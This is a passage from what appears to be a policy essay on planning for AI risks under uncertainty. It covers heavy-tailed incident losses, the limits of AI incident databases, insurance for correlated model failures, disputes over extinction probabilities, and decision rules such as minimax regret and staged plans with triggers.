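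Fear of building the wrong thing is the strongest of these reasons, but it applies mostly to the later stages of a project. Designing a protection costs less than building it, and much of a design stays useful if the threat changes. If the company in the first example had already finished its design stage when it made its forecast, the remaining two stages would together take a median of about 27 months, and the chance of being late would fall from 46% to 29%.

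## Preparing for incidents when a few cause most of the harm

Some safeguards will fail or arrive late, so governments and companies also have to prepare for the harm itself. The median is a poor guide for this, because any event with less than a 50% chance of happening has a median count of zero. A planner who relies on the median makes no preparations for such an event, however bad it would be.

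### A median of zero

The median biosecurity expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey gave a 0.3% yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths, or 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists. The median number of such epidemics in a year is zero in both cases, but expected deaths are at least 300 a year in the first case (0.3% of 100,000) and at least 1,500 in the second. The median stays at zero for decades, because even at 1.5% a year the chance of at least one epidemic takes 46 years to reach 50%.

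The median death toll also doesn't reflect the value of precautions. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make live influenza virus, and at 0.4% if AI companies also guarded against jailbreaks and the law required suppliers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. On those figures, the precautions would save at least 850 lives a year on average, but the median death toll is zero with or without them.

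Using the median expert's probability can lower the estimate further. If nine experts say 0.3% and the tenth says 10%, the median is 0.3% but the average is 1.27%, so expected deaths are about four times as high using the average.

### What the incident databases count

For incidents that happen every year, a planner needs separate forecasts of how many there will be and how bad each will be. *Dark Speculation* (2025) borrows a model from insurance, the compound Poisson process, to describe harm from advanced AI. Incidents arrive at random at an average rate of λ a year, and each causes a loss X drawn from a severity distribution, so

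expected yearly loss = λ × E[X].

Here E[X] is the mean loss per incident, and the median can't replace it.

Public data on AI incidents mostly concern λ. The AI Incident Database, which accepts reports from anyone and has editors check them, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, runs the larger *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which uses language models to sort the world's news. Its monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026. By about the start of October, it held some 18,000 entries, but that total includes "hazards", events that could plausibly lead to harm, such as Anthropic's warning to investors about catastrophic risks.

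The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor both depend on what journalists report and what editors or software look for. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) reports that the database added 148 records from May to July 2026. Many describe manipulated election videos in Kosovo, because Atherton had searched the local news there, and one describes a wrongful arrest from 2021. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* says that the OECD changed its sorting method in November 2024 and is still relabelling older entries. A trend that crosses that date may therefore partly reflect the change.

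The growth in counts may also reflect growth in AI use and in news about it. The OECD (2026) reported in January that incidents were rising in number but stable as a share of all AI-related events in the news. This doesn't show whether AI is becoming more dangerous, because news coverage doesn't measure use.

Self-driving cars allow a better check of incident databases, because California requires companies testing them to report every collision within ten days. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared these reports with the AI Incident Database from 2019 to early 2025. The database never gained more than four such incidents in a month, while the state recorded up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.12, and allowing for reporting delays raised it to 0.20 at most. A regulator who used the database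 to decide which months were dangerous would have done little better than chance.

An agency can still forecast its workload from the number of incident reports it has to read. A ministry that wants to know how much harm AI does also needs data on severity, which are more limited. The MIT AI Incident Tracker held 1,498 incidents in June 2026 (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, 2026). The tracker grades each incident for ten kinds of harm, but the grades show only which incidents are worse, not by how much, so nobody can calculate a mean loss from them. *RiskNet* (2026) finds a heavy tail in the number of news reports per AI incident, but that number measures attention and may have little to do with damage.

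*ERRORQUAKE* (2026) examines mistakes instead of incidents, grading the errors of 21 language models that anyone can download. For 17 of the models, errors became less frequent with severity more slowly than a thin-tailed exponential distribution would predict, but a pure power law was not the best fit for any of them. The severity scale had only eight steps above zero, so the study couldn't show how bad the worst errors might be.

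### Tails in other technologies

Planners therefore have to use data from fields with better records of losses. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) fits a lognormal distribution to cyber losses, with a median of $108,000 and a mean of $16.8 million. The mean is above the 90th percentile, which is $6.4 million. The log-spread is about 3.2, four times the 0.8 in the staffing and safeguard examples. An insurer that set aside the median loss for each event would have less than 1% of the money it needed.

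Some distributions have even heavier tails. In a power law, or Pareto distribution, the chance that an incident is larger than x is proportional to 1/x^a, where a is the tail exponent. Incidents at least ten times as large are about 16 times rarer with an exponent of 1.2, but only about 5.5 times rarer with an exponent of 0.74.

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, estimated a tail exponent of 0.7, give or take 0.1, for the number of people whose identity data each breach exposed. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, found nearly the same exponent, 0.74, for the number of firms that one cyber event harms, although a lognormal fits their data about as well. They used a language model to pick out more than 150 events with several victims from insurance claims made between 2020 and 2024.

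Both studies count victims, and the tail exponent for monetary losses may be different. If large events cost less per victim, with losses growing as the number of victims to the power 0.6, a tail exponent of 0.74 for victims becomes about 1.23 for money. But *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) measured monetary losses from 2008 to 2020 and still found exponents below 1 in most business sectors.

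Experts can underestimate the chance of extreme losses even in an established industry such as nuclear power. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) estimated a tail exponent of 1 or below for the cost of nuclear incidents from 1957 to 2011, whereas the industry's safety analyses implied that losses had an upper bound. The tail for AI incidents may be lighter or heavier, so a planner should try several exponents.

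### A worked example

Suppose the smallest incident that an agency handles costs $1 million, and costs follow a Pareto distribution with a tail exponent a. Then, in millions of dollars,

median = 2^(1/a) and mean = a / (a − 1), if a is above 1.

With an exponent of 1.2, the median harm per incident is $1.8 million and the mean is $6 million, 3.4 times as much. If a is the exponent, the worst fraction p of incidents causes a share p^(1 − 1/a) of all the harm, so the worst 1% cause 46% of it and the milder half cause 11%.

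An agency that sees 20 incidents a year has an 18% chance of seeing at least one from the worst 1% in any given year. Most years contain none, so staff who plan from a typical year leave out nearly half of the average harm.

More data improves the estimate of average harm slowly, if at all. With an exponent of 1.2, halving the typical error in the average takes about 64 times as many incidents. With an exponent of 1 or below, the mean is infinite and the sample average does not converge. With an exponent of 0.74, ten times as many incidents typically give an average about 2.2 times as high, because a larger sample is likely to contain a much larger worst case.

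Real losses can't be infinite, since the world contains a finite amount to lose. Capping the loss from one incident makes the mean finite again, but if the tail is heavy enough, the mean depends mostly on where the cap is set.

| Largest possible loss | Mean loss if exponent is 1.2 | Mean loss if exponent is 0.74 |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $2.8 million | $4.2 million |
| $1 billion | $4.7 million | $20 million |
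| $1 trillion | $5.7 million | $137 million |
| No limit | $6 million | Infinite |

Estimates of how often huge events happen are also unstable. Henderson and colleagues estimate that a cyber event a hundred times as large as the 2023 MOVEit data theft, the largest event in their claims data, would happen about once in 206 years and cost up to about $200 billion. The 206-year figure is the average of 10,000 estimates, each from a random resampling of their data, and those estimates had a standard deviation of 621 years.

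Averaging waiting times also makes the danger look smaller. Suppose one estimate puts the wait at 10 years and another, equally good, puts it at 400. The average wait is 205 years, but the average yearly chance is about 5%, or one in 20. By Jensen's inequality again, the yearly chance to use for expected losses is higher than one in 206, possibly several times higher.

### When one model fails for everyone

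A large incident can also consist of many small ones that happen together. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed computers at companies around the world on the same day. A defect in one AI model could similarly harm a large part of the economy, because three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026).

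Suppose 1,000 firms use the same model, and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given year. If the failures are independent, about ten firms fail each year. Now suppose half of each firm's risk comes from its own mistakes and half from a 0.5% chance that the model fails for everyone.

| Failures per year | Independent | Half the risk shared |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 10 | 10 |
| Median | 10 | 5 |
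| 90th percentile | 14 | 8 |
| 99th percentile | 18 | 12 |

When the firms share a model, the mean stays the same and every other figure in the table falls, but the worst case is now 1,000 failures. A planner who switched from the median to the 90th percentile would still conclude that the shared model had made the firms safer, because a percentile does not reflect disasters rarer than its cut-off.

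### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman showed that under certain conditions, heavy tails make the expected value of one more dollar in an uncertain future infinite. Cost-benefit analysis would then justify giving up almost everything today to protect that future. Weitzman called this result the dismal theorem.

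The theorem assumes that a dollar becomes more valuable without limit as people approach having nothing, and that the planner must use limited data to estimate how widely outcomes are spread. Averaging over bell curves of different widths gives a distribution with heavier tails than any one of them, and no finite amount of data makes those tails thin.

If a dollar is worth four times as much to someone half as rich, as in Jones's model, it is worth 100 times as much to someone whose income has fallen to a tenth of what it was.

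| Income falls to | Probability | Value of a dollar | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 1% | 100 | 1 |
| A hundredth | 0.1% | 10,000 | 10 |
| A thousandth | 0.01% | 1,000,000 | 100 |

Each outcome is ten times rarer than the one above it but adds ten times as much to the total. If the table continues forever, the total is infinite.

William Nordhaus replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* (2011) that the result holds only under special conditions, including a value of consumption that rises without limit. Someone with those preferences would pay any sum to deflect an asteroid that might destroy everything, however small the chance of a hit. People don't behave like that, and a government couldn't, because it has one budget for many remote dangers. Robert Pindyck argued in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) that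 once the value of a dollar has a ceiling, a heavy-tailed forecast doesn't necessarily justify more precaution than a thin-tailed one, and can sometimes justify less.

Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that no policy should rest on an infinite total, and Weitzman accepted that the infinity wasn't literal. But the ceiling on losses then becomes one of the most important numbers in the analysis. If the table stops after its first row, the total is 1, and if it stops after the third, the total is 111.

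The epidemic figures depend in the same way on the ceiling assumed for deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that deaths above 100,000 follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 0.74, and that the yearly risk of an epidemic that large is 1.5%. Expected deaths are then about 14,000 a year if no epidemic could kill more than 8 million people, and about 104,000 a year if one could kill 8 billion. Planners should therefore publish the ceiling they used and show the results for other ceilings.

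### The average of the worst cases

To summarize the tail in a single figure, a planner can use the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which risk managers call conditional value at risk. *Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) describes how to estimate it from a simulation by finding the level that separates the worst 5% of simulated losses from the rest, then averaging the losses at or above that level.

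In the example of 1,000 firms, the average over the worst 5% of years is 17 failures a year if the risks are independent and 109 if half the risk is shared, so it reflects the danger that the percentiles miss. For the epidemic, the 95th percentile of deaths is zero whether the risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, but the average over the worst 5% of years is at least 6,000 deaths at the lower risk and at least 30,000 at the higher.

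The measure is infinite, like the mean, if the tail exponent is 1 or below and losses have no ceiling. It is also hard to estimate from records, since 20 years of data contain only one year in the worst 5%. Someone who minimised it alone would ignore the other 95% of cases, including most of the cost of precautions.

Duffey's proposal for AI systems avoids that last problem by using the measure as a limit. It rules out any plan whose worst-case average or chance of breaking a stated constraint is too high, then picks the remaining plan with the best expected result. A ministry could choose between incident plans in the same way, though it would have to defend the limit it set.

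### Response capacity

The critical ratio still gives the percentile to staff for when each unit of unmet need does the same harm. Suppose the work an incident requires follows a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.2, and the smallest incident needs one response team. Incidents then need six teams on average.

| Plan for | Teams | Incidents that exceed capacity | Average need left unmet |
|---|---|---|---|
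| Median | 1.8 | 50% | 4.5 teams |
| 90th percentile | 6.8 | 10% | 3.4 teams |
| 99th percentile | 46 | 1% | 2.3 teams |

An agency that plans for the 90th percentile can fully handle nine incidents out of ten, but it leaves more than half of the total need unmet. Even 26 times the median capacity only halves the unmet need. Keeping 46 teams on the payroll would be wasteful because most would be idle in almost every incident.

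A better plan is to keep a permanent staff for ordinary incidents and arrange in advance to borrow people for rare ones, for example from security firms or the armed forces. Borrowed help is less reliable when one model fails everywhere, because every agency will want the same specialists at once. The agency should therefore estimate how many specialists would be available then, which may be far fewer than the agreements provide for.

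It can also try to make large incidents smaller. When the NotPetya malware spread in 2017, some companies that it hadn't reached shut down their computers to keep it out. Henderson and colleagues give this as a reason to think their power law overstates the largest losses. An AI company can release a model to a few customers first, or keep a tested way of switching it off. Limiting the worst case is worth more spending when the tail is heavier. If such measures reduced the largest possible loss from $1 trillion to $1 billion, the mean loss in the earlier table would fall from $137 million to $20 million with an exponent of 0.74, but only from $5.7 million to $4.7 million with an exponent of 1.2, which gives a lighter tail.

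### Insurance limits

Insurers deal with heavy tails by capping what they pay. In the same example, a policy with a $10 million limit pays an average of $4.2 million per incident, even though the average loss without a ceiling is infinite. The limit lets insurers price the risk, but the customer, the victims or the government must bear the losses above it.

A limit on each policy doesn't protect the insurer when many customers claim at once. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) adds a term for this to an insurer's expected payout. With N customers, ordinary claims of m each, and a probability q that a model failure costs every customer L, the expected payout is

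N × m + q × N × L.

Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, ordinary claims average $20,000 per customer a year, and each year there is a 0.5% chance of a failure that costs every customer $2 million. The expected payout is $30 million a year, but a year with the failure costs over $2 billion. If premiums only matched the expected payout, the failure would bankrupt the insurer unless it had large reserves or had passed on some of the risk.

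Trout and colleagues therefore advise insurers to exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the models while those losses remain uninsurable. They suggest other ways to cover the largest risks, including a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, government backstops, and catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose money if a specified disaster happens. They warn that insurers might otherwise withdraw suddenly after a disaster, as they did from terrorism cover after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That withdrawal froze construction projects and grounded aircraft.

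Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that a specialised insurer for AI catastrophes is unlikely to appear unless the law requires developers to buy cover. Ordinary policies typically exclude such risks, and a broad requirement to buy insurance would mostly lead to cover for routine accidents. A narrow requirement for catastrophic cover could also make developers safer if the insurer inspected them and set conditions. But even a specialised insurer would need to limit its payouts, so a government should decide before a disaster how much of the loss above that limit it will pay.

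## Choosing a plan when the probabilities are disputed

The strongest objection to planning with the whole range is that forecasters know least about the tails. Expected deaths from an epidemic, for example, can differ sevenfold depending on the largest death toll a planner thinks possible, and no record shows which assumption is right. An agency that plans on the tails may therefore spend heavily because of someone's guess. It might do better to plan on the median, where forecasters have more evidence and can correct each other.

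### Ways to justify a probability

The fullest case against relying on estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction is *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that a forecaster can justify such an estimate to a sceptic only by pointing to similar past events, deriving it from a trusted theory, or asking the sceptic to trust her judgement.

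Car insurers can estimate risk from past accidents because thousands of similar drivers have had them. Nothing comparable exists for extinction by AI. People have tried basing estimates on animal extinctions and the industrial revolution, but neither shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. Astronomers can estimate the risk of large asteroid impacts, which nobody has observed, because physics lets them extrapolate from the thousands of small ones they have seen. No such theory exists for the technology and governance that AI risk depends on.

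That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. In a forecasting tournament in late 2022, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction by AI before 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The 75th-percentile expert's estimate was at least a hundred times the 25th-percentile superforecaster's. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

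Narayanan and Kapoor think a good track record can't show whom to trust about rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything. One reports it exactly, and the other never reports less than 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the exact forecaster scored better.

That number is so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions, so luck in the questions hides the difference in skill. If they answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or roughly 1,100 if every event had a true probability below 1%. A patient institute could therefore detect a habit of exaggerating small risks. But it couldn't show that skill at predicting rare storms carries over to predicting extinction by AI, so the lack of similar past events remains the serious problem.

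Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published numbers are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to join the field or take up forecasting, and under the scoring rule the penalty is unlimited for a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens. They add that someone who is unsure of a probability gets the best expected score by reporting the mean of her range, although the median might be closer to what she believes. But reporting the mean is not a bias for a planner's purposes, because she needs it to decide whether a precaution is worth taking, as the dispute over Bates's essay showed.

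The remaining argument, a political one, is that a government has to be able to explain why it restricts people, especially when the restrictions hurt some people more than others, as a ban on releasing models that anyone can download would. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a state shouldn't limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They want governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A commenter on their essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restricting AI development would increase it. The commenter added that a good policy should also help if the risk is high.

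These are good reasons to distrust a figure such as 3%, but they don't make the median a safe basis for a plan. An official who prepares for the median arrival date is also guessing about the tail, by assuming that early arrival is too unlikely to be worth preparing for. Arrival dates are also easier to forecast than extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasting AI milestones, because forecasters can build up a track record on them.

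### The probability at which the plan changes

A planner can often avoid the dispute by calculating the probability of early arrival at which her choice would change. She first has to put numbers on the losses from preparing too late and too early, which Sarma and colleagues describe only in words.

Suppose a government is considering three plans for a dangerous capability that could arrive early, in the middle of the forecast range, or late. It could aim to be ready by the median date, which falls in the middle period. It could do everything now. Or it could take the cheap steps now, such as designing safeguards and training evaluators, and do the rest when it sees an agreed warning sign, called a trigger. The losses below are invented and include harm and the cost of preparing. The last column is based on a 25% chance of early arrival, 35% of middle and 40% of late.

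| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready by the median date | 100 | 5 | 10 | 30.75 |
| Everything now | 20 | 20 | 40 | 28 |
| Cheap steps now, the rest on a trigger | 40 | 12 | 15 | 20.2 |

The staged plan is best on these probabilities, although the median plan has lower losses in two of the three periods. A sceptic may reject the 25%. Let p be the chance of early arrival, with the remaining probability split evenly between middle and late. The median plan then loses 100p + 7.5(1 − p) on average and the staged plan loses 40p + 13.5(1 − p), so the median plan is better only if

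60p < 6(1 − p), which means p < 1/11, or about 9%.

How the remaining probability is divided between the middle and late periods makes little difference. The break-even probability is 10.4% if all of it goes to the middle period and 7.7% if all of it goes to the late one. Doing everything now beats the staged plan only if the chance of early arrival is above 45%. Officials who put that chance at 12%, 25% and 40% can therefore adopt the same plan without settling their disagreement. Someone who puts it at 5% would choose a different plan, so the useful question to settle with that person is whether the chance is above or below 9%.

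Wrongly choosing the median plan is also a larger mistake than wrongly choosing the staged plan. If the government adopts the staged plan and early arrival was never possible, it loses 6 points more than it would have with the median plan. If it adopts the median plan and the true chance of early arrival was 25%, it loses about 10.5 points more on average than it would have with the staged plan, and 60 points more if the capability does arrive early.

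### When the stakes are disputed too

The 100 points lost by a government that is caught unprepared is the harder number to defend. It includes a guess about catastrophe, and the higher it is set, the smaller the probabilities that can affect the choice of plan. The other losses in the table are fixed, and if arrival is early, the staged plan is always assumed to lose 40% as much as the median plan, and doing everything now 20% as much.

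| Median plan's loss if arrival is early | Staged plan beats median plan if p is above | Everything now beats staged plan if p is above |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 25% | 73% |
| 100 | 9% | 45% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 8% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.08% |

The last row illustrates Sarma and colleagues' worry that appealing to catastrophe can justify almost any spending. Narayanan and Kapoor compare such arguments to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God, however unlikely he is to exist, because the loss from being wrong is infinite. They write that even a 1% chance of billions of deaths would support drastic measures such as stopping AI development.

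A planner can answer the worry by requiring anyone who proposes a plan to set a ceiling on the loss, as in the dispute over Weitzman's theorem, and to give evidence that the spending reduces the loss. In the last row, doing everything now is attractive only because it is assumed to halve the enormous loss that remains under the staged plan. If the extra measures removed only a hundredth of that loss, the break-even probability would rise from 0.08% to about 4%, and if they made things worse, they would not be justified at any probability.

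In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argue that experts disagree about whether some policies would help or harm, as well as how much. For example, restricting who can have powerful AI might help contain a superintelligence, but it might also concentrate the market, so that many services depend on one model and share its flaws. They recommend "no regret" measures, including early warning systems, better technical expertise in government, whistleblower protections and mandatory reporting of harmful events.

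Most of those measures would fit among the cheap steps of the staged plan, so people who disagree about extinction can agree on much of the plan. They are likely to disagree about measures such as licences for training large models, which look useful on one view of AI and harmful on another. Anyone deciding on licences has to judge which view is more likely to be right.

### Minimax regret

Some decision rules don't use probabilities. The best known is minimax regret, from Leonard Savage's *The Theory of Statistical Decision* (1951). A plan's regret in a given future is its loss minus the loss of the best plan for that future. The rule is to choose the plan whose largest regret across the possible futures is smallest.

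| Plan | Early | Middle | Late | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready by the median date | 80 | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Everything now | 0 | 15 | 30 | 30 |
| Cheap steps now, the rest on a trigger | 20 | 7 | 5 | 20 |

The staged plan is again the best choice under this rule. The result would be just as strong if early arrival had a 1% chance, even though the median plan would then lose less on average: 8.4 points, compared with 13.8 for the staged plan.

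The recommendation can also change when someone adds an option that the rule would not recommend. Suppose an official proposes halting AI development, with losses of 0, 60 and 60. The best possible loss under early arrival falls from 20 to 0, so the staged plan's largest regret rises to 40. Doing everything now still has a largest regret of 30, so the rule switches to that plan. The halt has a largest regret of 55 and the highest expected loss of the four plans. An interest group could therefore change the recommendation by proposing a plan it doesn't expect to be adopted.

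Savage knew that minimax regret had faults, and meant it for groups who are vague about their probabilities but agree that some plan's largest loss is acceptably small. By the 1972 edition of *Foundations of Statistics*, he had come to list minimax rules among "ill-founded" statistical devices. Minimax regret is still useful as a check. If minimizing expected loss leads to the same plan, as it does here with the original three plans, the choice doesn't depend on the exact probabilities. If the two rules lead to different plans, the probabilities matter, and the planner can work out the break-even probability.

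### Robust decision making

Three futures are too few for most policies. Lempert, Popper and Bankes (2003), in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years*, extended the idea of regret to thousands of futures. Their method, robust decision making, is meant for cases where people can't agree on the model, the probabilities or the values. Analysts write a computer model that generates many plausible futures, choose a candidate plan, and search for the futures in which it has high regret. They revise the plan to deal with those futures and search again. They consider probabilities only at the end, when a few weaknesses remain that they can't remove.

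Their example was economic growth and pollution over the twenty-first century. One plan set a near-term target of no growth in pollution in both rich and poor regions. Searching from 500 random starting points, the researchers found that this plan failed badly when cleaner production in poor countries cost about ten times as much as in the past, because the target then wrecked those countries' economies. So they tried a "safety valve" plan, which kept the target but allowed it to be relaxed if the yearly cost went above 1% of GDP.

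The safety valve did well in 2,227 of 2,278 simulated futures and badly in the other 51. Lempert and colleagues found the plan that performed best in those 51, which had firm but looser targets, and calculated that it would become the better choice overall once each bad future was nearly ten times as likely as each of the others. The 51 would then have a total probability of a little under 19%, compared with about 2% if all the simulated futures were equally likely. This is the same kind of break-even as the 9% in the three-plan example. It lets people discuss whether the bad futures are that likely, instead of arguing about dozens of uncertain inputs.

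A group of RAND experts then tried to make the plan fail with surprises such as a global epidemic or a sudden leap in technology. Allowing for the leap in technology cut the break-even from ten times to about five times, or roughly 12% in total.

The method still relies on probabilities, because the choice of futures to simulate acts as a set of weights. If the analysts had included more futures with expensive clean technology, more than 51 would have been bad and the break-even would have changed. Lempert and colleagues advise including doubtful futures rather than leaving out one that might matter, then removing implausible ones after discussion. That is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it gives a lot of influence to whoever decides what is plausible.

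A model can also omit whole options. One had no education policy, so nobody could use it to test whether schools were a better investment than pollution targets. A similar model for AI would have to represent how governments and rival companies respond to each other, and researchers have much less data on that than on economic growth. *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (Lempert, 2019) presents the method as a way to use computers to make better decisions instead of better predictions. The method is most useful for stress-testing a plan that someone already favours.

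### When waiting is reasonable

The staged plan does well partly because it postpones the expensive work until the government knows more. If the government could learn the arrival period before choosing, it would pick the best plan for that period, and its expected loss would fall from 20.2 to 10.75. Perfect information would therefore be worth up to about 9.5 points. Waiting for it is reasonable if learning takes few resources and the government can reverse any harm that happens in the meantime.

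Economists have studied this question for AI itself, asking how fast society should adopt a technology that might prove harmful. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, each industry can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new one may lead to a disaster, and some industries that have switched could not then switch back. Society becomes more confident with each year that passes without one. If μ is the probability that a disaster will ever come and λ is the rate at which it would arrive, then

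dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ),

so the odds of disaster, μ/(1 − μ), shrink by a constant proportion each year. In the numerical example μ starts at 20%, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to appear, and half of the industries using the new technology can't switch back. After 20 quiet years μ has fallen to about 8%, and after 40 to about 3%.

Industries should therefore switch gradually. If the old technology grows by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, the last industry should switch after about 40 years. If the new technology grows by 3.8%, the wait is almost 60 years. Adoption should be slower when progress is faster because the damage grows with the technology's power, while a short delay gives up little compared with benefits that keep growing. This holds only when the damage would exceed the technology's output. For smaller harms, adoption should be faster when progress is faster.

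The 40 years shouldn't be taken as a forecast. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling the median estimate in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, the kind of number that Narayanan and Kapoor reject. Starting from 2% in the same formula shortens the wait with the slower-growing technology from about 43 years to about 14. The argument for gradual adoption holds at both probabilities, but the timetable depends heavily on which one is used.

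The model also assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes instead that harms show up only through use. It has two periods, and using AI fully in the first reveals whether it is harmful. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if harmful, damage of 4 per period, and the second period counts for 90% as much as the first. Without any learning, a planner should adopt AI only if the chance of harm is below 25%. If she can withdraw it after the first period, she should adopt it fully at any chance up to 39%, because finding out whether it is harmful is worth the risk of one bad period. If she can't withdraw it, she should adopt it fully only below 15%, and at 25% she should start with half.

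Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman about how people learn, but all three conclude that irreversible harm is a reason to go slowly. Whether harm can be reversed also matters when choosing safeguards. A chatbot that gives poor advice produces complaints quickly, and the company can correct it, so a regulator can reasonably wait for evidence before writing detailed rules. A company can't recover a model's weights once someone has stolen them, so security has to be in place before there is any evidence of theft. Spending can be irreversible too, which is a reason to postpone building a large specialised facility but not designing it.

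### Triggers and their failures

A staged plan depends on a good trigger. Sarma and colleagues recommend concrete triggers, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects without help, or automating more than half of AI research. Either event should make planners reconsider any policy that assumes slow progress.

They also warn against treating such signs as automatic triggers for a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and saturated tests that their designers expected to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute what they mean when the time comes. For example, evaluators who had seen the same evidence disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold for automated research.

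The three-plan example can include this risk. Suppose the government's loss from early arrival is 90 instead of 40 if it ignores or misses the trigger. If that happens half the time, the staged plan's expected loss rises from 20.2 to about 26.5, still lower than the 28 for doing everything now. If it happens more than about 62% of the time, doing everything now is better. A government that has ignored several earlier warnings should therefore put more of the work into the first stage.

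Matching the response to how easily it can be undone can also make failure less likely. An automatic trigger suits cheap, reversible steps, such as starting an extra round of tests or releasing a reserve budget. For a step that is hard to reverse, such as banning a kind of model, the trigger should require named officials to decide by a fixed date and publish their reasons. The plan also needs a way to stop. Lempert and colleagues' safety valve worked because it relaxed the target when costs rose too far, and a safeguard programme could similarly stand down if the capability hasn't appeared by an agreed date.

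Different policies also need different triggers. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on what AI can demonstrably do, even before anyone sells it, and would let job programmes respond to observed job losses. Governments still need to set up the means to respond beforehand, because expanding unemployment insurance or retraining takes years of legislation. For security, Sarma and colleagues advise assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines, since being caught unprepared would be much worse than building evaluation capacity too early. They warn about this asymmetry argument elsewhere, but it is much easier to defend here because the expense is modest and specific.

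### Which futures deserve more weight

People who accept a broad range of dates for transformative AI still disagree about where to concentrate their effort. In his Forethought essay, Toby Ord argues against waiting for the uncertainty to clear, because it probably won't clear until transformative AI is nearly here, when only blunt responses will be possible. He recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge by giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, since the world would be least prepared for it. But he suspects that people already working on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival.

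Ord's example is a book, which takes about five years to plan, write, publish and have an effect. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI arrives within that time, so the book's expected value is about 80% of what it would otherwise be. A five-year project is therefore still worth choosing if it would otherwise be at least 1.25 times as valuable as a quick one. The same holds for founding a research field or training students, whose benefits can compound. When Ord met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, AI governance was barely a field, and now hundreds of people work in it.

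The strength of this argument depends on the forecast. For someone who gives a 50% chance of arrival within five years, the long project must be twice as good as the quick one to be worth choosing. Ord also accepts that work done now may be worth more because few people are doing it, and that this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that a person whose best option takes five to ten years to pay off should stay with it about half the time. He adds that different governments and companies may be in charge by 2035, so long projects shouldn't depend on the details of today's politics.

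Another argument for looking further ahead is that if people manage to build AI that is safely under control, they will probably have had a long time to work on it, perhaps because they agreed to slow down. A planner who wants success might therefore plan for those longer futures. Suppose the chance of success is 10% if AI arrives early, 40% if it arrives in the middle period and 60% if it arrives late. With the probabilities given above, early arrival accounts for only 6% of the futures that go well. That is below the 9% break-even, so a planner using these weights would choose the median plan.

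Giving early arrival little weight because it usually goes badly would be a mistake, because a plan should be judged by how much it improves each future. In the three-plan example, preparing cuts the loss from early arrival by 60 points or more, so discounting that future gives up the largest gain available. If preparation made no difference to early arrival, all three plans would lose the same amount there and the planner could ignore it. The real disagreement is about how much preparation would help if time were short. And if the long futures are long because people acted to delay arrival, that work has to start early.

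### Why policy seldom acts on predictions

Even a well-chosen plan may have no effect. Leicht observes in *Powerless Predictions* that AI forecasts have become sophisticated, but people close to the forecasters mostly ignore those forecasts in their policy work. Few people turn a forecast into a political strategy. He thinks AI safety advocates in 2023 and 2024 failed to anticipate how commercial interests and party politics would turn against them, or how quickly compute thresholds would become imprecise, and that this contributed to the veto of a California bill.

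According to Leicht, AI policy changes mainly in short windows, for example after the first major misuse or the first visible wave of job losses. An organisation can use a window only if it already has proposals ready and credibility on the subject. He therefore wants each organisation to bet on one narrow prediction. An organisation that expects job losses to come first would ally with unions and hire accordingly, accepting that it may become nearly obsolete if something else happens. Funders would hedge by supporting organisations with different bets.

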